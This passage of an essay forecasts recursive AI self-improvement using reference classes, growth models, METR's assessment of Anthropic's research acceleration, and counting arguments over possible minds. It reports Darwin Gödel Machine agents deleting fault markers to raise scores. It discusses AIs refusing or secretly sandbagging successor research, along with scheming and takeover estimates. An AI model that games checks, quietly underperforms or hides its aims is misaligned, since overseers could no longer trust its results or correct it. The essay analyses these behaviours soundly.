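| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 6 | 25% | 50% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |
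| 8 | none left | 0% |

Each empty drawer leaves fewer places where the letter could be, so the next drawer becomes more likely to hold it. But the two drawers out of reach also become more likely to hold it, so the chance that the letter is in the desk falls. It falls slowly at first, and is still 50 per cent after six of the eight drawers have been found empty.

For AI, each drawer is a stretch of time, and the drawers out of reach stand for the possibility that it never arrives. Commenters in the 2011 thread worked out the chance that AI would ever arrive, starting from 90 per cent in 2000. They tried several assumptions about when it would arrive if it did, three of which appear below. The first spreads the probability of arrival evenly over the century. The second gives AI the same chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, with an average wait of 50 years. The third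 requires five breakthroughs in a row, which take 50 years on average. The same assumptions also give the chance that AI arrives in the next ten years, which the thread's author had asked about.

| If AI has not arrived by | 2000 | 2050 | 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spread evenly:* ever | 90% | 82% | 47% |
| next ten years | 9% | 16% | 47% |
| *Same chance every year:* ever | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| next ten years | 16% | 14% | 11% |
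| *Five breakthroughs:* ever | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| next ten years | 0.3% | 28% | 15% |

In all three cases, the chance that AI ever arrives falls as years pass without it, but it is still at least 77 per cent after fifty years. The chance that AI arrives within the next ten years keeps rising until 2090 if the arrival is spread evenly, and falls from the start if every year is equally promising. With five breakthroughs, it rises to about 29 per cent in the mid-2050s and then falls, which is the turning point the author was looking for.

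If AI fails to arrive, a forecaster who was confident about the date has to give up sooner on AI ever coming. One commenter started with a 90 per cent chance that AI would ever come, and used a bell curve for the date, centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. If AI has not come by 2070, the chance that it ever will drops to 17 per cent, because the curve put nearly all the probability before that date.

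Davidson found the same pattern when he allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible. If he starts by giving this possibility a 20 per cent chance and uses his central case as the alternative, 64 years without AGI raise it only to 23 per cent. If the alternative gives AGI a 1 in 10 chance in the first year, the same 64 years raise it to 67 per cent. He also tried models in which AGI takes several breakthroughs, so that the yearly chance starts low, rises and later declines. After a few decades these agreed with his simple model to within a factor of two, because he had assumed nothing about how many breakthroughs remained, and there might be only one left.

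Whether an estimate should fall over time depends on the forecaster's beliefs. Evidence about which possibilities remain, such as a breakthrough or a newly discovered obstacle, should usually change the estimate more than the passing of another year.

### Which past cases count

Davidson's numbers depend on treating AGI as another ambitious technology, or another transformation of work. People have disputed such choices for as long as they have applied the outside view to AI. In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a reference class for events that supposedly have no precedent. A forecaster could collect all the cases in which someone predicted an unprecedented event, and count how often the event happened and how long it took.

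In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of what he would find before he chose his reference class. Hanson could equally have chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source listed the cases, so whoever collected them would have to decide which were relevant, and could easily remember the ones that suited the conclusion. Yudkowsky thought that an outside view needs data close to repeated draws from the same source, such as the results of the last dozen times people tried nearly the same thing.

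Hanson's best-known reference class is a series of jumps in growth. In 2008 he presented it in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for IEEE Spectrum, which describes history as a sequence of economic eras with abrupt changes between them. His longer series also reaches back before there were economies:

| Growth mode | Began about | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | 34 million years (brain size) |
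| Humans | 2 million years ago | 230,000 years (population) |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 860 years (population) |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 58 years at first, about 15 now (economy) |

Each new mode grew roughly 60 to 270 times as fast as the one before, if industry's growth is measured at its present rate. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by the same factors gives three weeks to three months for the next mode. Hanson estimated a week to a month. From the gaps between the jumps, he judged that another was perhaps overdue already and would be well overdue in a century. Ten years earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he had used a different model of growth and took historical trends to suggest a fast mode in roughly a century and a half.

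Four jumps are a very short series, and the table measures them in three different units. The LessWrong commenter Brian Holtz, who counted only two such transitions in human history, doubted that anyone could assume there would be more, let alone that they would fit a simple formula. Ege Erdil, who had built a model of this kind, replied that assuming present growth will continue forever is no better justified, and that any forecast of future transitions needs some model. Erdil is right that the present growth rate is not a safe default, but a model fitted to so few cases should come with a very wide range of error.

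Another LessWrong writer, taw, put the same event in a much less favourable class, that of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. According to taw, such beliefs have come true 0 per cent of the time, so people should dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion. Even if that count is right, it doesn't justify that conclusion. After 100 failed prophecies, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1/102, or about 1 per cent. Davidson's correction might well lower that figure, but neither method gives a chance of zero after a run of failures.

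Yudkowsky called this sort of exchange "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he offered his own class, which contained the origin of life and the shift from evolution's designs to human ones. It suggests that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look foolish. Somebody will be able to say afterwards that AI was like the origin of life if it takes off suddenly, or like a failed prophecy if nothing happens. Yudkowsky concluded that people choose the class to fit what they already believe.

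The evidence for the outside view comes from much simpler tasks. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had usually finished those one day before the deadline too. Their last few essays would therefore have been a better guide than their own predictions. But Yudkowsky argues that this works because the next essay differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. He compared it to drawing another ball from a barrel after already drawing many similar ones.

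That test is harder to apply to Hanson's jumps than it sounds. Self-improving AI may in a sense pass it, because it may differ from farming and the evolution of brains no more than they differ from each other. But there have been few such jumps, and they have so little in common that they provide little evidence about the next one.

In a 2008 blog debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed choosing the forecasting method to fit the case. When engineers can predict each part precisely, as with the path of a moon rocket, they can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before. When the new case closely resembles many old ones, and people tend to be too optimistic, the record of the old cases gives better forecasts. For something new with different causes, he recommended a "Weak Inside View", in which forecasters think about the causes but draw only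 loose conclusions, and only where the arguments point strongly one way.

His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Human engineers produced that growth while thinking at human speed. If minds running a million times faster did the engineering, he expected progress to speed up, but would not say by how much. It is plausible that progress would speed up, but the argument doesn't give a probability for S.

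Replying to Yudkowsky's post, Hanson denied using the outside view to end the discussion. He said he had argued about the subject for a long time and had relied on much more than one projection. He saw the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, and thought the important question was how well tested a forecaster's concepts are. Economists have applied concepts such as growth rates to many different events, and Hanson wanted to see how well Yudkowsky's concepts, "intelligence" and "self-improving", had worked for other people. He wasn't very confident in his own series either, and in the 2008 debate he put the probability that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

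Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, later argued that people should stop using the term "outside view" and name the specific method they are using. The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class. He had since heard people use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and distrusting ideas that sound strange, and he guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Because these methods share a name, people can credit all of them with the experimental support for the original one. One reader thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since that acknowledges there are others.

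In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff instead collected as many reference classes as he could. He used them to estimate how likely AGI would be to cause human extinction within fifty years, and what share of human resources it would come to control. Depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, his estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction, and from 5 to 60 per cent for control of resources.

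The estimates varied widely between reference classes. One class covered known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, and gave at most a 0.056 per cent chance of extinction. Another covered what happens to other species when a much more intelligent one appears. Its highest figure was 67 per cent, based on evidence such as the loss of large animals after humans arrived. A third counted threatening inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, so the result depends heavily on the prior. Freitas-Groff started with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival. Adding 81 inventions that didn't cause extinction gives a chance of 0.5/82, or 0.6 per cent.

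Freitas-Groff knew the "tennis" objection but did not think it made reference classes useless. Some classes are more plausible than others, and collecting them shows which ones a forecaster must rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone very worried about extinction, for instance, is probably thinking of what humans did to other animals. This seems the best use of reference classes when none fits closely, because people can examine the comparison behind a disputed number. But his figures concern what AGI would do once it existed, so they can't be used to estimate whether anyone will build it.

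### From S to D

Davidson's 8 per cent is an estimate for AGI, which is close to step A in Nielsen's chain. To estimate the chance of self-sustaining improvement, a forecaster must multiply that figure by the chance that such machines would go on to improve themselves. Nielsen's moderate range for that step, 0.2 to 0.8, gives 1.6 to 6.4 per cent by 2036, plus whatever chance there is of reaching S without AGI. A commenter in the 2011 thread noted that if human-level AI arrived and no takeoff followed shortly afterwards, people should sharply reduce their estimate of the chance that one would ever happen.

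Hanson's jumps bear more directly on S, since it is hard to see how an economy could double every month unless something were speeding up its own improvement. But they don't show what that something would be. In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected whole brain emulation to arrive before hand-coded AI. He thought emulation was two to six decades away on reasonable trends, while most veteran AI researchers thought hand-coded AI was many decades off. Yudkowsky thought hand-coded AI was more likely to come first. The two could have accepted the same forecast for the next jump in growth and still disagreed about D.

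The other reference classes have the same gap. They record whether people reached a goal and how long it took, but not whether the successful design resembled anything in nature. A class for D would have to count something else, such as how often inventions copy living things that already do the same job.

A forecaster could try to estimate D by counting failures separately for each route. Suppose that de novo AI has failed for 70 years and whole brain emulation for 20 (an invented figure). Laplace's rule gives them chances of 1/72 and 1/22 for the next year, so if exactly one of them succeeds, it is de novo AI about 23 per cent of the time. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 for both routes, the chances are 1/370 and 1/320, and the share rises to 46 per cent. If emulation starts out ten times harder, at 1/3000, the share is 89 per cent. The three calculations use the same failures and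 differ only in how hard they assume each route was at the start, which a forecaster has to estimate by studying the routes themselves.

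## How far self-improvement has come

The two lowest grades of self-improvement already exist, although Davidson counted years of failure. Software has tuned its own settings for decades, and some AI agents have rewritten their own code since at least 2025. A forecaster who means either of these by S can put P(S) at 1. In the third grade, AI does much of the research on its successor. Whether people have reached this grade depends on how much human help the forecaster allows. Nobody has shown self-sustaining improvement.

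### Programs that rewrite code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs and scores any version of it. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve puts some earlier versions from a database into a prompt, and a language model, Gemini, proposes edits. The evaluator scores the edited program, and promising versions go into the database to serve as examples in later prompts.

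Most of the programs that AlphaEvolve improved were unrelated to AlphaEvolve itself. For instance, it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. But it also made one piece of the code for training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this contributed slightly to the development of its own successor.

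AlphaEvolve's help was very slight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a saving of 1 per cent is worth about three days of ordinary progress. AlphaEvolve also did not retrain its own language model, and people wrote the evaluator.

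The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented in the same month, edits itself more directly. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with a few simple tools for reading and changing files. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and those with few descendants.
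2. That agent reads the record of a task it failed and proposes a change to its own code.
3. It makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weaker version sometimes leads to a better one later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and begun comparing several solutions before choosing one.

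When the researchers left all the editing to the original agent, the scores improved less. This suggests that the later agents were better at making improvements as well as at the test, which is effective recursion on a small scale. But the language model, the tasks and the rule for picking parents stayed the same. An agent could learn to use its model better but could not get a better model, so its gains probably have a ceiling, as they did for Yampolskiy's compiler. In one experiment, some agents raised their score by deleting the markers that the researchers used to detect a fault, without fixing the fault.

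Weco AI's AIDE² follows a similar pattern, but its hidden evaluations are harder to cheat. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wen, 2026) concludes that such systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that nobody has yet shown improvement that reliably accelerates.

### Research on the next model

Many of the published figures on AI's share of AI research come from Anthropic. The company said that by May 2026 Claude was writing 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software. It also reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

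Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's time, and AI does 80 per cent of that coding instantly. Work that used to take 100 hours still takes 60, so it goes about 1.7 times as fast. To speed it up much more, the AI also has to help choose experiments and interpret the results.

There is some evidence that AI can help improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did better 64 per cent of the time. But the companies' own tests show mixed results. Models generally beat people who have spent 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing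 devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it evidently thinks they are worth the expense.

The laboratories produced all these numbers about their own products. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found the conclusion inadequately supported. Part of the case rested on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys badly.

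Anthropic then let a small METR team spend 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining results for released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives as the main finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

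The true uncertainty is larger than that interval. Lorica notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports two more of METR's caveats. The acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper.

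The cause is also open to dispute. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training computation faster than before. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* discusses some sceptics who replied that the company's growth seems to come from computation spending that is growing even faster. METR's finding only partly answers them, because experiments and coding agents also need computation.

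Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states this at the start. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

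Anthropic also had money at stake. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the company was about to sell shares to the public and hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion, and a company that seems close to self-improving AI may attract investors. But Anthropic had not always exaggerated. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. It adds that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

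Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The estimate of 1.9 has such a wide margin that it is compatible with either view.

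On the broad reading, Anthropic has probably reached the third grade, though not the full autonomy at its top. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning. Writing in a personal newsletter, therandomarchivist also reports in *2027* that OpenAI rated a new model "High" for self-improvement in November 2026, but this is weak evidence.

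### When each gain speeds up the next

AI tools might double the pace of research once and then help no further, just as a faster computer might, so doubling alone does not make improvement self-sustaining. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a more demanding test, in which each system must help build a next version that is better at making improvements. A similar gain must then take less work, or the same resources must bring a bigger gain, and this must continue from version to version. Anthropic's faster progress also came while AI companies were rapidly hiring and buying chips, so it doesn't show what AI could sustain alone.

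Cunningham and colleagues worked out the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Hold the number of researchers and computers fixed, and let E be the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when A rises by 1 per cent. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

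A^(E − 1)

If E is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises. If E is below 1, growth slows down, because the rising difficulty of the next gain outweighs the extra ability. Suppose that the first doubling of A takes 12 months:

| E | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 |

If E stayed at 1.2 forever, each doubling would take so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case. No real system could double infinitely many times, so E would have to fall eventually, but a few years with E above 1 could still change a great deal.

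E is the sum of two effects. One is the direct effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this direct effect is well below 1 because researchers find the easy ideas first. The other is a feedback loop in which better methods make AI more capable, which helps it find more methods. If the direct effect is 0.3 and the loop adds 0.5, E is 0.8 and progress slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the loop adds 0.9, E rises to 1.2 and progress accelerates, even though ideas are no easier to find.

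To see where AI stood in 2026, the paper used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. It also assumed that research effort and efficiency both triple each year, so in the long run multiplying effort by 2.7 also multiplies efficiency by 2.7. For the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, a gain of 6.5 points must therefore multiply research effort by at least 2.7, which is roughly 15 per cent more effective research for each point.

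The measured gain was smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. The paper describes this as very likely an overestimate. Even at face value, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point, and the condition would have required a gain of nearly twelvefold. The paper concludes that the loop was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

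METR's later investigation makes that conclusion less certain. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. On the same calibration, a true doubling of research effort would be enough to close the loop if the newer model scored less than 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. But research effort also depends on the computation available to test ideas. If productivity and computation matter equally, doubling productivity multiplies research effort by only 1.4, and the gap between the models would have to be less than about 2.3 points. The productivity figures also come from informal polls and interviews, so they are poor evidence that the loop has closed.

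The result depends on the assumptions at least as much as on the polls. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and another that it grows tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate in their formula lowers the required gain from 15 to about 7 per cent per point, so the measured 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, now that companies devote so much computation to coding agents, and that would raise the required gain again. The calculation identifies what to measure, but it can't yet establish whether AI meets the requirement.

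Cotra started from METR's finding and estimated how much help researchers must be getting. Progress comes from training computation as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If human labour and computation for experiments matter equally in finding methods, the labour must speed up 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she put the speed-up needed by now at about tenfold, though she was very uncertain. This is close to what the employees reported.

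Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But in Cotra's arithmetic, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress, because the rest of the process limits how much AI helps. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on whether E is above 1, and we can't tell that from a single measured doubling.

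According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's documents estimated the company's pace at no less than 1.5 and then at about 1.7, before METR estimated it at 1.9. The last rise came from adding unreleased models to the data, so these estimates can give the false impression that progress sped up within weeks.

E could also rise above 1 and fall back. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient lowers the total from 100 units to 55, and even reducing its computation to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. Some of that work is near a natural limit, since code that runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can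 only become twice as fast. They call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

AI might also improve faster and faster at this sort of work without getting much better at anything else. That would satisfy S, since the improvement would sustain itself, but it would not be an intelligence explosion in the usual sense.

### Reasons for an AI to refuse

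These models treat AI as a tool that does whatever research its owners want. The law professor Peter Salib questioned this assumption in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People worry that an AI far more capable than they are might pursue its own goals at their expense. Salib argued that an AI with goals would have the same worry about a more capable successor, and so might choose not to build one.

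An AI might try to avoid the problem by giving its successor a copy of its own goal. Salib imagined an AI that makes paper clips and gets credit only for those it makes itself. If it copies this goal into a better machine, that machine will get credit only for its own paper clips, so the first AI will have created a competitor. Giving both a shared score doesn't solve the problem, because training may have given the first AI a goal slightly different from the score, such as bending metal. The successor might learn to raise the score by casting paper clips in moulds, which wouldn't achieve the first AI's goal.

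Salib then considered three abilities that an AI might gain: improving itself, recognizing the danger of doing so, and aligning its successor (making sure that the successor shares its goals). These can arrive in six orders. The AI stops and waits in the three orders where it recognizes the danger before it can align a successor, and goes ahead in the other three. Salib thought that recognizing the danger was the easiest ability and alignment the hardest, so he expected a pause. He also thought that AIs could cooperate well enough to keep any one of them from going ahead alone. He predicted that progress would plateau for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way."

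By late 2026 AI was speeding up research on its successors, and METR saw no sign of levelling off. This is some evidence against Salib's prediction that AIs won't want to improve themselves, but he was writing about AIs of roughly human ability that pursue their own goals, and today's systems may not qualify. People also choose the research projects, so a reluctant AI could hold back only by refusing the work or by doing it badly without anyone noticing.

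Salib's expectation that an AI would understand the risk to its goals before it could improve itself looks doubtful for some kinds of self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code without first having to understand that risk. The risk was also smaller, because its language model stayed the same and better editing tools are unlikely to change what an agent is trying to do. Salib's argument applies mainly to an AI that trains a new model, and only if that AI cares what happens to its goals.

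The possibility that AIs would prevent self-sustaining improvement is still a reason to lower P(S) a little for the highest grade. To use invented numbers, if such improvement has a 0.6 probability of becoming technically possible, and there is then a 10 per cent chance that AIs prevent it, P(S) falls from 0.60 to 0.54. A much larger reduction would require AIs that are both unwilling to improve themselves and able to overrule the people who want them to. Human opposition may be a greater obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments could also restrict the research itself.

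### Probabilities people have stated

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously will exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would be at the top of the third grade. The strong grade needs a further step, because an AI could do all the research on its successor while each improvement took longer than the last. If Nielsen's moderate range for such a step, 0.2 to 0.8, applies here, multiplying it by Clark's figure gives a 12 to 48 per cent chance of a system that could sustain its own improvement, though the acceleration might begin after 2028. Improvement could also become self-sustaining while people still did some of the work, which would raise the chance.

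In 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

Those forecasts date from August 2025, before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues assume that ECI scores rise by a fixed amount each time effective compute doubles. If so, scores rising 1.9 times as fast mean that effective compute is also growing 1.9 times as fast. By October 2026 Anthropic would have gone nearly halfway from the old rate to triple that rate, with more than two years left. The forecasters would then have good reason to raise their estimates, especially the 8 per cent, but they would have almost no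 reason to do so if METR's lowest figure, 1.1, is right. A tripling could also come partly from companies buying more chips, so even a correct forecast of it would not give the probability that improvement sustains itself.

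## Counting the possible minds

Forecasts like these estimate whether humans will build a self-improving program but leave open whether it would think like a human. One argument suggests that it almost certainly would not, because human minds occupy a tiny part of *mind design space*, the set of all possible designs for a mind.

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman wanted to explore the many different abilities of animals and machines, and the designs behind them, rather than look for a single line between things with minds and things without. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) adds extraterrestrial minds and minds that could have evolved but never did.

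Yudkowsky drew a map of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). All humans fit into a tiny dot. Around the dot are smarter minds that would still be people in some sense, and around those is whatever they might grow into. AIs could be anywhere in the much larger remainder, so two of them might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Yudkowsky concluded that people should avoid claims about what all minds would do, or what no mind would do. He did not estimate how likely people are to build a mind outside the dot.

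The commenter in the 2011 thread came closer to doing so by suggesting that the best design for self-optimization is unlikely to be roughly human, because so many others are possible. But people may well build the first design that works, which need not be the best. Even the best design is best for some reason, so the number of alternatives doesn't show how much it differs from the human one.

### From a count to a probability

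Yudkowsky considered mind designs of a trillion bits or less, of which there are about 2 to the power of a trillion. If only 100 of those bits had to have particular values for a mind to be humanlike, one design in 2^100, or about 10^30, would be humanlike. If people were equally likely to build any of the designs, P(D|S) would be about 1 − 10^−30.

The calculation depends on "equally likely". Let w(d) be the probability that people build design d, given that they build a self-improving program. Then

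P(humanlike | S) = the sum of w(d) over all humanlike designs

and P(D|S) is 1 minus this sum. Mathematicians call such a set of weights, which add up to 1, a *probability measure*. Counting gives the right answer only if all the weights are equal. They are equal for lottery tickets, because the draw gives every ticket the same chance, but nobody chooses the design of an AI by lottery.

Many of the weights must be zero, because D is conditional on S and most designs presumably can't improve themselves. Suppose there are a trillion designs, of which a million are humanlike. If one in ten humanlike designs can improve itself, but one in a million of the others can, that leaves 100,000 humanlike candidates and about a million others. Humanlike designs are then about 9 per cent of the candidates, although they are only a millionth of all designs.

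Yampolskiy (2014) equates minds with software in *The Universe of Minds* and argues that the space of possible minds is infinite. That would make counting even harder, because a fraction of an infinite set can depend on the order in which someone lists its members. Listing the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on makes half of them seem even. Listing them with two odd numbers before each even one, as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, makes only a third seem even, though both lists eventually include every number.

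Even a small set of designs can give two answers. Suppose only ten designs can improve themselves. Eight are de novo AI, and the other two, a brain-inspired design and a whole brain emulation, count as humanlike.

| Route | Designs | Chance if every design is equally likely | Chance if every route is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | 8 | 80% | 33% |
| Brain-inspired AI | 1 | 10% | 33% |
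| Whole brain emulation | 1 | 10% | 33% |
| *Humanlike designs in total* | 2 | 20% | 67% |

If someone thought of 90 more de novo designs that differ only in small details, the 20 per cent would drop to 2 per cent, while the 67 per cent would stay the same.

Both columns use the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Laplace's rule for sunrises relies on it. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) notes that the principle has no rigorous formulation in the standard mathematics of probability, so we can't use that mathematics to tell valid uses of the principle from invalid ones.

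Bertrand's paradox is a well-known example of a probability that depends on how a random choice is made, and *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) applies it to AI. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. How likely is a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if the chord's two end points are picked at random, 1/2 if the chord is drawn at right angles to a radius through a random point on that radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is picked at random from the whole area of the circle. The post concludes that "random" means nothing here until someone says how the chord is chosen.

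One commenter objected that almost any reasonable way of weighting an AI's possible goals gives very little weight to goals friendly to humans, unless someone deliberately builds in a lot of specific information. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The objection is a good one against weightings that ignore how people make AI, and it applies to humanlike designs too. But AI developers do build in a lot of specific information about humans, which could shift the weights enormously.

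### The dispute over counting

The best-known dispute about such arguments concerns "scheming", in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers while planning to gain power. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out an argument that training is likely to produce schemers because so many goals would lead an AI to scheme. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic.

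In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, showing it only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to answer the remaining problems has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways get almost every problem wrong. Such networks still learn to solve new problems, although counting alone would lead us to expect them to memorize their examples and fail on new ones.

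Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to memorize by rewarding them for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many were close to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5 per cent of new cases right. Ordinary training evidently doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

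Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted combinations of a network's settings instead of functions (complete lists of questions and answers). Many more combinations can produce a simple function than a complicated one, because a simple function leaves more of the settings free to take any value.

Counting functions and counting memory settings can give opposite results. Suppose a program has 100 bits of memory. The rule for addition takes 20 bits, and the other 80 can hold anything without affecting the answers. Memorizing the examples takes 60 bits, and the other 40 determine the answers to new problems. There are 2^40 different functions that memorize the examples and only one that adds, so the memorizing functions outnumber addition by about a trillion to one. But 2^80 settings of the memory add correctly and only 2^40 memorize, so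 the settings that add outnumber those that memorize by the same ratio.

Hubinger's correction explains why a network might learn to add, but it doesn't give a value for D. Nobody knows how many settings of a large network would make it resemble a human mind, or how closely training follows such counts. Another commenter asked what counting adds once simpler possibilities get more weight. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

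Counting has also led people to the opposite worry, that machines can't become humanlike by learning. Van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that reaching human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. The essay *counting arguments and ai* describes their proof as basically a counting argument, because it relies on a fifteen-minute conversation having about 10^270 possible situations. The essay argues that the problems people want to solve are not random, and that methods that work on one often work on others. A learner doesn't need to see every possible conversation, just as the network didn't need to see all 100 million sums.

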